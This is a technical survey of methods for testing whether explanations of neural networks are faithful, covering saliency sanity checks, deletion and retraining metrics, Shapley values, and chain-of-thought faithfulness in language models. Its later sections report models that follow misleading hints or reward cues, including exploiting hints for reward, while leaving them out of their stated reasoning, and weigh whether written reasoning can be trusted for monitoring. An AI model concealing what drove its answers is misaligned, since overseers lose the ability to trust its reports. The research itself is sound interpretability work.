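A heat map that explains a network should depend on what the network has learned. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested this by replacing a trained network's weights with random numbers and drawing its maps again. Their largest network was Inception v3, which sorts photographs into the categories of ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled images. They randomized its weights in 17 steps, starting at the output and working back until the whole network was random. After each step they compared the new map with the original by Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two maps rank the pixels identically and about 0 when the rankings are unrelated. A method fails the test if the correlation stays high as the weights are randomized.

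In their other test, they shuffled the labels of the training images, so that a picture of a 3 might carry the label 7, and trained a new network until it had memorised more than 95% of the shuffled labels. Such a network can only guess on new images. If its maps still look like those of a properly trained network, the maps can't be explaining how pictures relate to labels.

Plain gradient maps and GradCAM maps changed substantially in both tests. GradCAM uses the gradient at one of the network's last layers to draw a coarse heat map. Guided backpropagation, which computes a gradient but sets negative values to zero on the way back through the network, failed. It produces crisp pictures of the object, but they hardly changed even when every weight was random, and they looked much like the output of an edge detector. Guided GradCAM, which multiplies the GradCAM map by the guided backpropagation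 map, also failed.

Integrated gradients had a mixed result. This method averages the gradient along a path from the baseline to the picture and multiplies the average by each pixel's difference from the baseline. In one photograph, the outline of a bird remained visible in the map after several blocks of the network had been randomised. But when Adebayo and colleagues kept the map's signs, counting evidence for and against the class separately, the rank correlation with the original map fell to zero almost as soon as they randomised the top layers. They trace the surviving outline to the multiplication. A pixel equal to the baseline gets an attribution of zero from any network, so with a black baseline, a white digit on a black background stays visible whatever the weights are.

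Failing this test counts against a method, but only for purposes in which the weights matter. Adebayo and colleagues accept that a map which ignores the weights may still reflect the network's architecture, but it is useless for finding faults in what the network learned. Passing is much weaker evidence, because a program that scattered dots at random, using the network's weights to start its random number generator, would draw a new map whenever the weights changed and so pass. The test also may not distinguish between methods. In *Fast Hierarchical Games for Image Explanations* (2021), every method compared passed it.

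The failures can be challenged too, because *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the results depend on the images and the task. In a picture with one object, a map from any network has little else to highlight. The paper therefore used pictures containing both a digit and a shape, and trained one network to name the digit and another to name the shape. On tasks of this kind, guided backpropagation and the plain gradient both passed, so guided backpropagation's failure in the original test may be partly due to the pictures. Researchers still use the original test. For example, *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) uses it to check a new design of image network.

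### Removing the evidence

Deletion tests change the input but not the network. In pixel flipping, the version for images, a researcher masks pixels in order from highest to lowest attribution and records the score as it changes. A faster drop in the score indicates a better ranking. Insertion tests start with a masked image and restore the highest-ranked pixels first, which should make the score rise quickly if the ranking is good.

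For text, DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark of seven data sets, proposed two measures that many researchers have since adopted. Let v be the probability that the network gives to its predicted class, x the full text and R the words that the explanation highlights. Then:

- comprehensiveness = v(x) − v(x without R)
- sufficiency = v(x) − v(R alone)

Comprehensiveness measures how much the network's confidence drops when the words an explanation marks as important are removed. It should be high if the network relied on those words. Sufficiency measures the drop when only those words are kept, so it should be low.

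Suppose a network gives the review "dreadful acting and not funny" a 0.90 probability of being negative. One explanation highlights "dreadful" and another highlights "not".

| Highlighted word | Probability without it | Comprehensiveness | Probability from it alone | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dreadful | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.85 | 0.05 |
| not | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.40 |

"Not" scores higher on comprehensiveness because deleting it turns a complaint about the film's humour into praise. "Dreadful" scores much higher on sufficiency because it is negative on its own. Deleting "dreadful" makes little difference only because "not funny" remains. Low comprehensiveness can therefore mean either that the network did not use a word or that the remaining words were enough to produce a similar output.

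Explanations that rank words instead of selecting a few need a cut-off. DeYoung and colleagues removed the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of the words in turn and averaged the results. They also scored random rankings, because the scores depend heavily on the network and the data. On film reviews, LIME had a comprehensiveness of 0.187, against 0.058 for a random ranking, and a sufficiency of 0.093 against 0.330. On a fact-checking data set, attention weights were barely distinguishable from a random ranking, with a comprehensiveness of 0.037 against 0.034 and a sufficiency of 0.122 for both. On pairs of sentences that might contradict each other, attention weights did better than a random ranking on comprehensiveness (0.105 against 0.081) but worse on sufficiency (0.583 against 0.487).

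Infidelity, a measure introduced by Yeh and colleagues, checks the size of attributions, which comprehensiveness and sufficiency do not. When applied to masking, it adds up the attributions of the masked variables, subtracts the actual fall in the score, squares the difference and averages the result over many random maskings. For example, if an explanation attributes 2.1 to a dog's snout and masking the snout lowers the score from 2.2 to 0.4, the fall is 1.8 and the squared error is 0.09. Shanklin and colleagues prove that infidelity can also rank two explanations in the opposite order from comprehensiveness or sufficiency.

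A deletion test can also reject a correct explanation if that explanation measures something other than the effect of deletion. Wang and Wang make this point with linear models. For the score 5a + b, where a is 0.1 and b is 2, the gradient correctly ranks a first, because the score is five times as sensitive to a small change in a as to the same change in b. But setting a to zero lowers the score by only 0.5, while setting b to zero lowers it by 2, so the gradient fails the test.

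### Masked inputs are unlike the training data

The most serious problem with deletion is that masked inputs may be unlike anything in the network's training data. The score may fall because the mask removed evidence, or just because the network handles unusual images poorly.

Wang and Wang showed how large this effect can be. They masked ImageNet photographs in the order given by GradCAM and in random order, and recorded the scores of VGG-16. At first the random order lowered the score faster. The likelier reason is the pattern of the masking, not that random pixels matter more to the network than the ones GradCAM picked. GradCAM removes one connected patch, while random masking scatters holes across the whole picture. The other methods that did well, including the gradient and guided backpropagation, also picked isolated pixels.

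To separate the effect of the masked pixels' location from the effect of scattering them, researchers masked a random selection of the pixels that GradCAM ranked highest. The masked pixels stayed mostly within the region GradCAM had chosen but no longer formed a solid patch. The score fell faster than under either GradCAM's order or a fully random one, so both location and scattering contribute. A researcher can't tell from the fall in the score alone how much each contributes.

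*Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) shows that comprehensiveness can also be manipulated deliberately. A model can be made to behave differently on masked inputs than on real ones, which raises its comprehensiveness without changing its accuracy on real inputs.

A similar problem arises with language models. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) argues that comprehensiveness, sufficiency, deletion and insertion may penalise some attribution methods unfairly, because masking words according to different methods' scores removes different amounts of information. It proposes measures that correct for the amount removed. This makes the comparison between methods fairer, but the model is still tested on unusual sentences with words missing.

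### Retraining after removal

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, tried to avoid testing a network on unfamiliar altered images by training it on such images first. In their test, ROAR ("remove and retrain"), they replaced the pixels that a method ranked highest with the average colour in every training and test image. They then trained a new network from scratch on the altered training images and measured its accuracy on the altered test images. If the method had found the important pixels, the new network should do badly, because the information it needs is gone. They repeated this with 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% of the pixels removed, for 18 methods and three image datasets, training five networks each time.

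The case for retraining rests on one comparison. A network classified 76.68% of unaltered ImageNet pictures correctly. When a random 90% of the pixels were removed, accuracy fell to 0.5% without retraining, but only to 63.53% with it. The remaining tenth therefore still held most of the information needed to classify the pictures, and most of the drop without retraining occurred because the network had not been trained on pictures with pixels removed.

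Removing the pixels ranked highest by gradients, integrated gradients or guided backpropagation hurt performance less than removing pixels at random, on every dataset and at every level of removal. These methods also did no better than an edge filter that doesn't use the network. Averaging the maps from 15 noisy copies of an image, a technique called SmoothGrad, didn't help. But squaring the maps before averaging them, or taking their variance instead, gave rankings that were much better than random.

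A good explanation can do badly in ROAR, so this result is weaker evidence against the three popular methods than it looks. In the chest scan example, the engineers who retrained without the hospital's marker were in effect running ROAR on a map of the marker. If the second network, which relied on the lungs, diagnosed pneumonia about as well as the first, the map would have done badly in ROAR even though it was faithful to the first network. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that the retrained network is a different one and that accuracy may not fall if the removed information exists elsewhere in the input. But they argue that when accuracy does fall, the removed pixels were very likely informative to the original network. *GANMEX* (2020) concludes that ROAR indicates how well a method finds the key features of a data set more than how well it explains a particular model.

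Hooker and colleagues designed an artificial data set to support ROAR. Only four of its 16 features carried information about the label. They fitted a linear model to the data, then removed features in the worst possible order, starting with the 12 uninformative ones. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly, which made this order look like a good ranking of the features by importance. With retraining, accuracy did not fall until all 12 were gone. They count this as a success for ROAR, and it is one if the aim is to find informative features. But the formula that generated the data adds a shared source of noise to all 16 features, and a fitted linear model will generally use the 12 uninformative features to estimate that noise and subtract it. The original model did rely on those features, as the test without retraining indicated.

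*Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) points out that the network retrained in ROAR can also use the positions of the missing pixels as clues. If a method cuts a bird-shaped hole in every picture of a bird, the retrained network can learn to recognise the hole. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) reports that ROAR also has a persistent bias in favour of blurry maps.

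Some independent evidence supports the charge that ROAR rewards blurriness. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) ran ROAR on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, and found that accuracy held steady for integrated gradients and guided backpropagation until 70% of the pixels were removed. GradCAM, whose maps are smooth, did much better, and slightly better than the paper's own method. Smoothing that method's maps raised it to about GradCAM's level. Blurring makes the removed pixels form patches, which a network can't fill in from neighbouring pixels as easily as isolated dots, but it adds nothing to what a map reveals about the network.

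### Planting the answer

The remaining approach is to create a case in which the experimenters know the answer, such as the pictures with a digit and a shape. If the label depends only on the shape and the digit varies independently, a network that labels new pictures accurately must be using the shape, so a map that highlights the digit is wrong. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* reports that, on these pictures, the maps highlighted the object that determined the label.

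Planted truth is better evidence than human annotations, which many data sets offer as ground truth, as Zheng, Shirani and colleagues (2024) point out in *F-Fidelity*. It shows what the network uses, provided that the network has no other way to succeed. If the planted shapes also differed slightly in brightness, the network might have learned the brightness, and the experimenters would be judging its explanations against the wrong answer. Even without such a leak, accuracy proves only that the network uses the shape, not which of the shape's edges or corners matter.

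Some researchers use models whose reasoning is known by design. In linear models like those of Wang and Wang, the weights show each pixel's contribution. For text, DeYoung and colleagues exempted systems made of a selector and a predictor from their faithfulness tests, though Jacovi and Goldberg's "Iran" example shows how much of its reasoning such a system can still hide. To test attributions to components inside a network, *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) proposes making a known edit to a sentence and checking whether the attribution picks out the components that responded to it.

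Planted truth can also be used to test faithfulness metrics themselves. *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics* (2025) edits models so that the experimenters know which of two explanations is faithful. A metric's "diagnosticity" is the share of such pairs in which it scores the faithful explanation higher. Random scoring would give a diagnosticity of about 50%.

All these cases are weak tests because they are easy. A method that finds a planted square in a small network may still fail on a large one that combines hundreds of clues, which is the kind of network researchers need explanation methods for.

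### Do the tests agree?

GradCAM passed the test with scrambled weights, and guided backpropagation failed it. In Wang and Wang's deletion test, guided backpropagation beat GradCAM, which did worse than a random ranking in the early part. In ROAR, GradCAM came near the top on CIFAR-10, while guided backpropagation did worse than a random ranking. A researcher could therefore make either method look better by choosing which test to report.

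Broader comparisons also find that metrics disagree. According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), Tomsett and colleagues found that several popular metrics correlate only weakly, and that the method ranked highest by one metric is often ranked lowest by another. Metrics also disagree about written explanations from language models. *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* (2026) applied two metrics, each of which labels an explanation faithful or unfaithful, to four models' explanations of their answers to the ECQA question set. The labels conflicted in 36% to 54% of cases, depending on the model, and in 48% on average, close to the 50% expected from two independent coin tosses.

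Zheng and colleagues tested several metrics against a known ranking. They added increasing amounts of random noise to an established method's maps, reasoning that a good metric should rank the less noisy maps higher. They then removed the highest-ranked parts of each image and compared each metric's ranking of the maps with the known one. On their scale, −1 is a perfect match and +1 is a complete reversal.

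| Metric | GradCAM, CIFAR-100 | GradCAM, Tiny ImageNet | SmoothGrad-Squared, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion | 0.81 | −0.97 | −0.68 |
| ROAR | 0.99 | 0.63 | −0.66 |
| Partial deletion | 0.20 | −1.00 | −1.00 |
| F-Fidelity | −0.60 | −1.00 | −1.00 |

With GradCAM on CIFAR-100, deletion and ROAR nearly reversed the correct ranking of the maps, scoring the noisiest best. The pattern Wang and Wang found could plausibly explain deletion's result, since noise breaks up GradCAM's patch and scattered holes do more harm. Zheng and colleagues attribute ROAR's result to leaked information. The outline of a clean GradCAM patch may reveal the class, and noise blurs the outline. If so, ROAR's known faults can skew its results in opposite directions, since its bias towards smooth maps should have favoured the clean ones.

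Partial deletion, which earlier work proposed as R-Fidelity, removes only a random part of the highest-ranked region, which keeps the image closer to normal. F-Fidelity does this too, but first trains the network a little further on images with random parts removed. It needs less computation than ROAR because the same retrained network can test every explanation method, and it leaks less information because the parts removed in training don't depend on any explanation.

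F-Fidelity was the best of the four in these comparisons, but its inventors ran them. The known order also assumes that adding noise makes a map worse, which is true only if the map was good to begin with, and that is what the metric is meant to measure. Because of the extra training, F-Fidelity, like ROAR, tests a different network from the one the explanation was made for, although F-Fidelity's is much closer to the original. The metrics agreed far better when Zheng and colleagues kept the highest-ranked parts and removed the rest, and all four then matched the known order almost perfectly on both collections of images. On film-review sentences, ordinary deletion did as well as F-Fidelity whether the highest-ranked parts were removed or kept. The amount of disagreement thus depends on the data, and it is greatest for images with their most important parts missing.

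Metrics can disagree for two reasons. They may measure the same thing with different errors, as when one of them reacts more strongly to strange inputs, and better engineering can reduce that. Or, as Shanklin and colleagues argue, they may measure different things, in which case better engineering would not make comprehensiveness and sufficiency agree about "dreadful" and "not". *Local Additive Feature Attribution* recommends using several diverse metrics and reporting where they conflict. This is sensible, but agreement among most of the metrics proves little, because pixel flipping, comprehensiveness and infidelity all run the network on altered inputs and so can all be wrong for the same reason.

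### Rejecting and confirming an explanation

Whether a test can refute an explanation depends on what the explanation means. Suppose the snout in a picture of a dog is given an attribution of 2.1. If this means that masking the snout in grey will lower the score by 2.1, a fall of 1.8 refutes it, even if the masked picture looks unnatural, because the claim was about that picture. If it means that the network uses the snout as evidence for a dog, the same measurement is much less conclusive. The score might fall because of the grey square itself, or stay the same because the ears are enough to identify a dog. Deletion can test this second claim only with further assumptions, and most heat maps are presented without specifying which claim is meant.

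If a method's maps stay the same when scrambling the weights completely changes the network's behaviour, the whole method can be rejected. A test with a planted answer can give a more specific reason to reject it, by showing that the method is wrong about a clue the network must have used. ROAR provides weaker grounds for rejecting an explanation of the original network, because a map that faithfully highlighted the hospital's marker would fail the test.

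None of these tests can confirm that an explanation gives the network's actual reasons. A planted answer comes closest, but only for the network it was planted in. The other tests check for consequences that a faithful explanation should have, but an unfaithful one may have them too.

A narrower claim, that an explanation correctly predicts the network's scores on a fixed set of inputs, can be confirmed. For example, a picture divided into ten patches has 1,024 masked copies, one for each choice of which patches to replace with a baseline value. If the explanation predicts the score on all of them, the claim is proved for that baseline value, because there are no other copies to test.

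## Are the reasons a language model gives for its answer faithful?

Readers have to interpret a heat map themselves, but a language model, which produces text by predicting one word after another, can explain its answer in sentences. Many models write a chain of thought, a series of steps that ends in the answer, and most will also explain an answer afterwards if asked. These explanations usually sound sensible, but experiments have found that they often leave out something that changed the answer.

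Agarwal, Tanneru and Lakkaraju (2024), in *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility*, attribute the sensible tone of a model's explanations to its training. A model first learns to continue vast amounts of human writing, and so learns to give the kinds of reasons people give. Developers then adjust it by reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards the responses that raters prefer. Raters can judge whether an explanation is coherent, but they can't see the computation it is supposed to describe, so the reward favours plausibility. Agarwal and colleagues suggest that this could work against faithfulness. They don't test the suggestion, but one of their examples shows how it might happen. A model asked for 5! (the product of the whole numbers from 1 to 5) may have memorised 120. A student would rather read 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 120, and a rater probably would too, even if the model never did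 that multiplication.

### Testing a reason against the score

Suppose a model answers C to a multiple-choice medical question, with a probability of 0.9, and gives the patient's fever as its reason. The output score is the log-odds of C, about 2.2. If the fever was the reason, removing it from the question should lower that score. *Position* (2026), which argues for training language models to be self-consistent, describes a test of this kind, in which researchers alter the factors described as decisive in the chain of thought and check whether the model then behaves as its reasoning implied. An unchanged score would not quite prove the explanation false, because the patient's cough alone might have been enough for the model to choose C.

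A chain of thought complicates the test because it is also part of what the model reads before it answers. If q is the question, r the written reasoning and a the answer, then

P(a | q) = Σ P(r | q) × P(a | q, r)

where the sum runs over every piece of reasoning the model might write. A detail in the question can therefore affect the answer in two ways. It can change which reasoning the model tends to write, or it can change which answer follows from the same reasoning. If a professor's opinion leads the model to build a medical argument for C, every step of the argument may contribute to the answer, yet a reader would never learn why the model argued for C in the first place.

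### Adding a hint

Turpin and colleagues introduced the best-known test in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). They added misleading features to questions, such as an answer suggested by a supposed expert or worked examples in which the right option was always the first. The models' answers shifted towards the option these features favoured, but their reasoning didn't mention the features. Agarwal and colleagues illustrate the problem with a model that judged whether "David Silva took a throw in" was a plausible sentence. When option B was "plausible", the model chose B and explained that throw-ins are common in football. When the options were swapped so that B was "implausible", it chose B again and explained that midfielders like Silva don't usually take throws.

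*Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) found that reasoning models, which developers train to write long chains of thought before answering, mention such cues significantly more often than other models do. Their rates can still be low. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), from Claude's developer Anthropic, used six kinds of hint. Young's *Lie to Me* (2026) reports that when a hint had changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time. The reasoning that left out the hint was also longer, on average, than the reasoning that admitted it.

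Young extended this test to 12 open-weight models. Each model answered 498 multiple-choice questions once without a hint and once with each of six hints, all of which favoured the same wrong option. A hint counted as influential if the answer changed to that option. One hint, which only reordered the options, was rarely influential. The other five were influential 10,276 times. Claude Sonnet 4 then judged whether the reasoning depended on the hint. Young compared these judgments with those of a second procedure, which searched the text for telltale phrases and sent the remaining cases to three other models.

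| The hint | Acknowledged, according to Claude Sonnet 4 | Acknowledged, according to the second procedure |
|---|---|---|
| The model chose this option in an earlier conversation | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor favours this option | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Tags in the question mark this option as the answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this option | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Unauthorised access to the answer key revealed this option | 79.4% | 88.4% |

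Claude Sonnet 4 labelled 69.7% of cases overall as containing an acknowledgement. Rates ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and a model's size hardly predicted its rate. The two procedures differ most on the professor's opinion, probably because a model can mention that opinion and then argue for the option on other grounds. Whether that counts as admitting the influence depends on what "acknowledge" means, and the choice of definition changes the result here by more than 40 percentage points.

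DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged hints 39% of the time in Anthropic's study and 74.8% in Young's, but this increase doesn't show that the model became more faithful. Young used more explicit hints and a broader definition of acknowledgement, and the provider may have updated the model. Whether a hint is helpful or harmful may also matter. Young cites a study by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones on 445 logic puzzles. Since all of Young's hints pointed to wrong answers, his rates may not generalize to helpful hints.

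Young also searched for keywords in the reasoning and in the final answer separately. About 87.5% of the reasoning texts referred to the hint, but only 28.6% of the final answers did. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero. Young suggests that models recognise the influence internally and then suppress it. The gap could also arise because the prompt told the models to select exactly one answer, so many may have written little else in their final answers, and because a keyword search also counts reasoning that merely repeats the question. The gap still matters to users who see only the final answer, since they would usually not learn about the hint.

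To show that a hint influenced a particular answer, an experimenter would have to run the question many times with the hint, without it, and with an irrelevant sentence in its place, and find that only the hint raises the probability of the chosen option. Young ran each version once, so some of the changed answers may have had nothing to do with the hint's content. If the hint did raise the probability and the model's reasoning never mentions it, the explanation is incomplete, although the stated reasons may still have contributed to the answer.

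### Cutting and editing the reasoning

Lanham and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, kept the question the same but changed the model's written reasoning. They either cut the reasoning short at different points and made the model answer immediately, or inserted a mistake into one step and let the model continue. If the answer stays the same no matter how much of the reasoning is removed, the answer was probably fixed before the model wrote the reasoning to fit it. They found that the reasoning affected the answer much more on some tasks than on others.

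An unchanged answer is easier to misread in the second version, because the model may have corrected for the inserted mistake, which would mean that it did use the text. The input is also one the model would not normally receive, as with masked images, because it probably would not have written the mistake itself.

*Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) measures the importance of a step in a chain of thought without editing the text. Du, Hoyle and colleagues took a finished chain of thought on a mathematics problem, went back to a given step and had the model complete the solution 50 times from there. The share of completions that reached the original answer estimates that answer's probability at that point. A step's importance, which they call its advantage, is how much including the step changes this probability.

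In one geometry problem, the model twice checked whether it had made an error. The first check did not change the probability of the answer. The second found a wrong sign in the position of one point and raised the probability from about 52% to 94%, or by about 2.7 in log-odds. To a reader, the two sentences look equally important. Language models that Du and colleagues used as judges also had trouble telling such steps apart. They did better than a simple baseline but well below the best result possible given the noise in the measurements. Training a judge for the task helped a lot when the final answer was wrong, but much less when it was right.

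These results come from small models, with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, solving mathematics problems. Du and colleagues also report that switching on long reasoning in the smallest model raised the share of responses already likely to end correctly at the first step from 24% to 61%. They take this to mean that the model had effectively solved more of the problems before it began to write. But each of the 50 completions includes the rest of the reasoning. A high probability at the first step shows that the model reliably reaches the correct answer, and it might do so only because it always writes out the necessary steps in some form.

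Another method changes the network instead of the text. Researchers make the model unlearn the knowledge behind one step and check whether its answer changes. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) calls the property this measures parametric faithfulness, as opposed to contextual faithfulness, and finds the two related but asymmetric. A step could therefore pass one kind of test and fail the other, so a convincing case would need both results for the same step. Rewriting the step to support D should move the answer from C to D, and removing the knowledge behind it should make C less likely even when the model is free to write a different argument.

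### Comparing the causes of the answer and the explanation

Yeo, Satapathy and Cambria (2024), in *Towards Faithful Natural Language Explanations*, looked inside the network. They reasoned that if an explanation reflects how the model reached its answer, the same internal states should produce both. They located those states by activation patching, which takes three runs:

1. The model reads the original question, and the researchers record its internal state at every word and every layer.
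2. It reads an altered question, in which they have replaced a few words so that a different answer becomes correct.
3. It reads the altered question again, but they restore one of the recorded states from the first run.

The effect of a state is the probability of the original output in the third run minus its probability in the second. Repeating the third run for every word and layer gives a grid of effects. Yeo and colleagues computed one grid for the answer and another for the explanation, and compared them by cosine similarity, which is 1 when the grids are proportional and 0 when they are unrelated. They replaced words because the usual alternative, adding random noise to them, made the model give both answers similar probabilities, as if it could no longer do the task.

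They tested three sizes of Google's Gemma 2, each in a basic version and a version tuned for chat, on 100 questions from each of three data sets. The chat version had higher similarity in all nine comparisons. For the largest model, similarity rose from 0.34 to 0.37 on common-sense questions and from 0.39 to 0.51 on spotting illogical statements. This is some evidence against the worry that tuning on human preferences makes explanations less faithful. But the prompts could also have affected the results, because the basic models saw three worked examples before each question and the chat models saw none.

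Yeo and colleagues also had GPT-4o rate the plausibility of the explanations, using human-written ones as a reference. Plausibility correlated positively with similarity across six models on each of two data sets, though they urge caution because the sample is small. The larger, tuned models tended to do better on both measures, so general ability could explain the correlation. The result does not show that the more plausible of two explanations from the same model is the more faithful one.

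More fundamentally, the method does not test whether the explanation's content is accurate. When asked what kind of parents make the happiest child, both the chat and basic versions of the largest model answered "loving couple". The chat version explained that a loving couple provides a nurturing environment, and its similarity was 0.56. The basic version had a higher similarity, 0.70, although it said only that the other options are related to parents but "loving couple" describes them best. An explanation could depend on exactly the same words as the answer and still misdescribe their role. To establish that the nurturing environment was the reason, researchers would have to find a state in the model that represents it and show that altering that state makes "loving couple" less likely.

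### Turning internal states into sentences

Anthropic's researchers have since tried to read such states directly. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) trains pairs of language models to describe activations, the lists of numbers that a layer produces at each word. One model turns an activation into a short English description, and the other reconstructs the numbers from that description alone. The pair is trained to make the reconstruction match the original as closely as possible, and the reconstructions recover 60% to 80% of the variation in the activations.

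Anthropic used the tool to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, partly to find things the model represented but did not write down. In one experiment, researchers asked the model for a random odd number, and it always gave one when it had no other instructions. When the system prompt included a formula that rewarded even numbers, the model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward, but the descriptions of its activations did. The researchers then changed "rewarded" to "penalised" in those descriptions, turned the original and edited versions back into activations, and added the difference to the model's own activations. This made odd numbers more common and had a larger effect than a random change to the activations.

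The descriptions may not be faithful either. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, by Šekrst and Geld, argues that a good reconstruction shows only that a description identifies the right activation. In their example, a description says that an activation responds to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and that it is the model deciding to soften bad news. The reconstructing model may need only the first part. The second part is a claim about what the activation does, and if it were false, the reconstruction would get worse only to the extent that the false wording changed the numbers the reconstructing model produced.

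An experiment on a small model supports them. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* trained one pair of models in the usual way, starting from Claude's summaries of the text, and another pair starting from deliberately false summaries. The second pair recovered 68% of the variation, against 70% for the first, although 99.3% of its claims were false. The false summaries had almost always quoted the end of the text correctly, which may explain much of the result, since a pair trained only on the part about the last word reached 67%. Anthropic's *Natural language autoencoders*, an announcement for general readers, says that descriptions become more informative as reconstruction improves. In this experiment, the share of true claims fell from 21% to 7.6% as reconstruction improved, even for the normally trained pair. Anthropic's own descriptions of Claude Opus 4.6 were more reliable,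 with 64% of claims about general themes true, but only 24% of claims about details.

These figures concern claims about the text, which anyone can check. Claims about what the model is doing are harder to check, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend treating the descriptions as hypotheses and confirming them by other means. Šekrst and Geld reply that other means are hardest to find in the cases where the tool is most needed, such as looking for a hidden aim that nobody planted. They want descriptions to separate what identifies a state from what explains it, and researchers to test a sample of the explanatory claims by altering the state, with stricter standards where a mistake would do more harm.

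The experiment with even numbers comes close to such a test. It shows that the state influenced the choice, but as Šekrst and Geld point out, the state could be a belief about rewards, a representation of the instructions or just a tendency towards certain outputs. We could tell these apart by their other effects. If the state is a belief about rewards, the same change should alter the model's choices when the reward is for something other than even numbers.

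### Informative without being complete

In 2025 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, published a reply to the hint studies titled *CoT may be highly informative despite "unfaithfulness"* (CoT stands for chain of thought). Someone watching a model for dangerous behaviour needs text that reliably shows signs of that behaviour, not a full account of the model's computation. Du and colleagues cite METR's post and another paper for the observation that reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs the reasoning to perform well.

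Hints are a poor test of whether a model's stated reasons are faithful, because a model can copy a suggested answer letter without writing out any reasoning. The written reasoning matters more on hard problems. Du and colleagues found that solutions to problems from AIME, a difficult American mathematics competition, nearly always contained at least one step that clearly changed the probability of the answer. Solutions to easier problems contained such a step less often. A monitor who reads a solution with such a step sees something the answer depended on, though the text may leave out other influences.

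The reply is weaker for behaviour that takes little reasoning. Young reports that in Anthropic's 2025 study, models that learned to exploit hints for reward mentioned doing so in under 2% of cases. To rely on written reasoning to detect a particular dangerous behaviour, a developer would have to show either that the model can't carry out the behaviour without writing down the steps, or how often the steps appear in the text when the behaviour occurs. Measuring how often models mention hints in exam questions doesn't show either of these things.

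## Is it enough that the parts of an explanation add up to the score?

Unlike a written explanation, a list of attributions has a total that can be checked. An attribution method is complete if its attributions for all the input variables sum to the score on the input minus the score on the baseline. The attributions for the invented dog picture meet this condition. The snout's 2.1, the ears' 0.9 and the lawn's 0.2 sum to 3.2, which is the picture's score of 2.2 minus the baseline's score of −1.0.

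Completeness looks like faithfulness because it leaves no part of the score unexplained. If the attributions summed to only 2.5, something the explanation didn't mention would have to account for the other 0.7. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (2022) describes completeness as a full accounting of the change in the score, which lets people read each attribution as a portion of that change. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) adds that completeness gives meaning to an attribution's size and sign. Many heat maps show only that the snout matters more than the lawn, but a complete one shows how much each contributes, in the units of the score.

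Completeness alone is a weak requirement, though, because it is only one equation, however many attributions there are. A method that gave the whole 3.2 to the patch in the top left corner would satisfy it, and so would one that gave every patch an equal share. Researchers therefore combine completeness with other requirements, called axioms, and look for a method that satisfies them all. The two best-known such methods are the Shapley value and integrated gradients.

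### The Shapley value

The Shapley value comes from a 1953 paper on games with several players, and it divides what a team earns among its members. To apply it to a picture, imagine starting with every patch masked and unmasking them one at a time. Each patch gets credit for the change in the score when it appears. Since this change can depend on which patches are already visible, the Shapley value averages it over all possible orders:

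a_i = Σ [ |S|! × (n − 1 − |S|)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of variables that does not contain i. v(S) is the score when only the variables in S are unmasked, and |S| is the number of variables in S. The first bracket is the share of orders in which exactly the variables in S appear before i.

Suppose the eight masked versions of the dog picture have these scores:

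| Unmasked | Score |
|---|---|
| nothing | −1.0 |
| snout | 1.4 |
| ears | 0.2 |
| lawn | −0.8 |
| snout and ears | 2.0 |
| snout and lawn | 1.6 |
| ears and lawn | 0.4 |
| everything | 2.2 |

The snout adds 2.4 if the ears are masked but only 1.8 if they are visible, because the ears supply some of the same evidence. The ears come before the snout in half of the orders, so the snout's attribution is the average, 2.1. The attributions always add up to the total change in score, because the steps in every order lead from −1.0 to 2.2. But adding the snout doesn't change the score by 2.1 in any of these pictures.

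As Deng, Zou and colleagues note in *Understanding and Unifying Fourteen Attribution Methods with Taylor Interactions* (2023), the Shapley value is the only method that satisfies four axioms together:

- Linearity: if one score is a weighted sum of two others, its attributions are the same weighted sum of theirs.
- Dummy: a variable that never changes the score gets zero.
- Symmetry: two variables with the same effect in every situation get equal attributions.
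- Efficiency: this is the game theorists' name for completeness.

### Integrated gradients

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, wanted a method based on the gradient, but the gradient alone can miss a variable's effect. In their example, a network has one input, and its score rises from 0 to 1 as the input goes from 0 to 1, then stays flat. At an input of 2 the gradient is zero, so the gradient method gives the variable no credit, even though it caused the entire rise in the score.

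Integrated gradients avoids this by adding up gradients all the way from the baseline to the input:

a_i = (x_i − x′_i) × ∫₀¹ [ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂x_i ] dα

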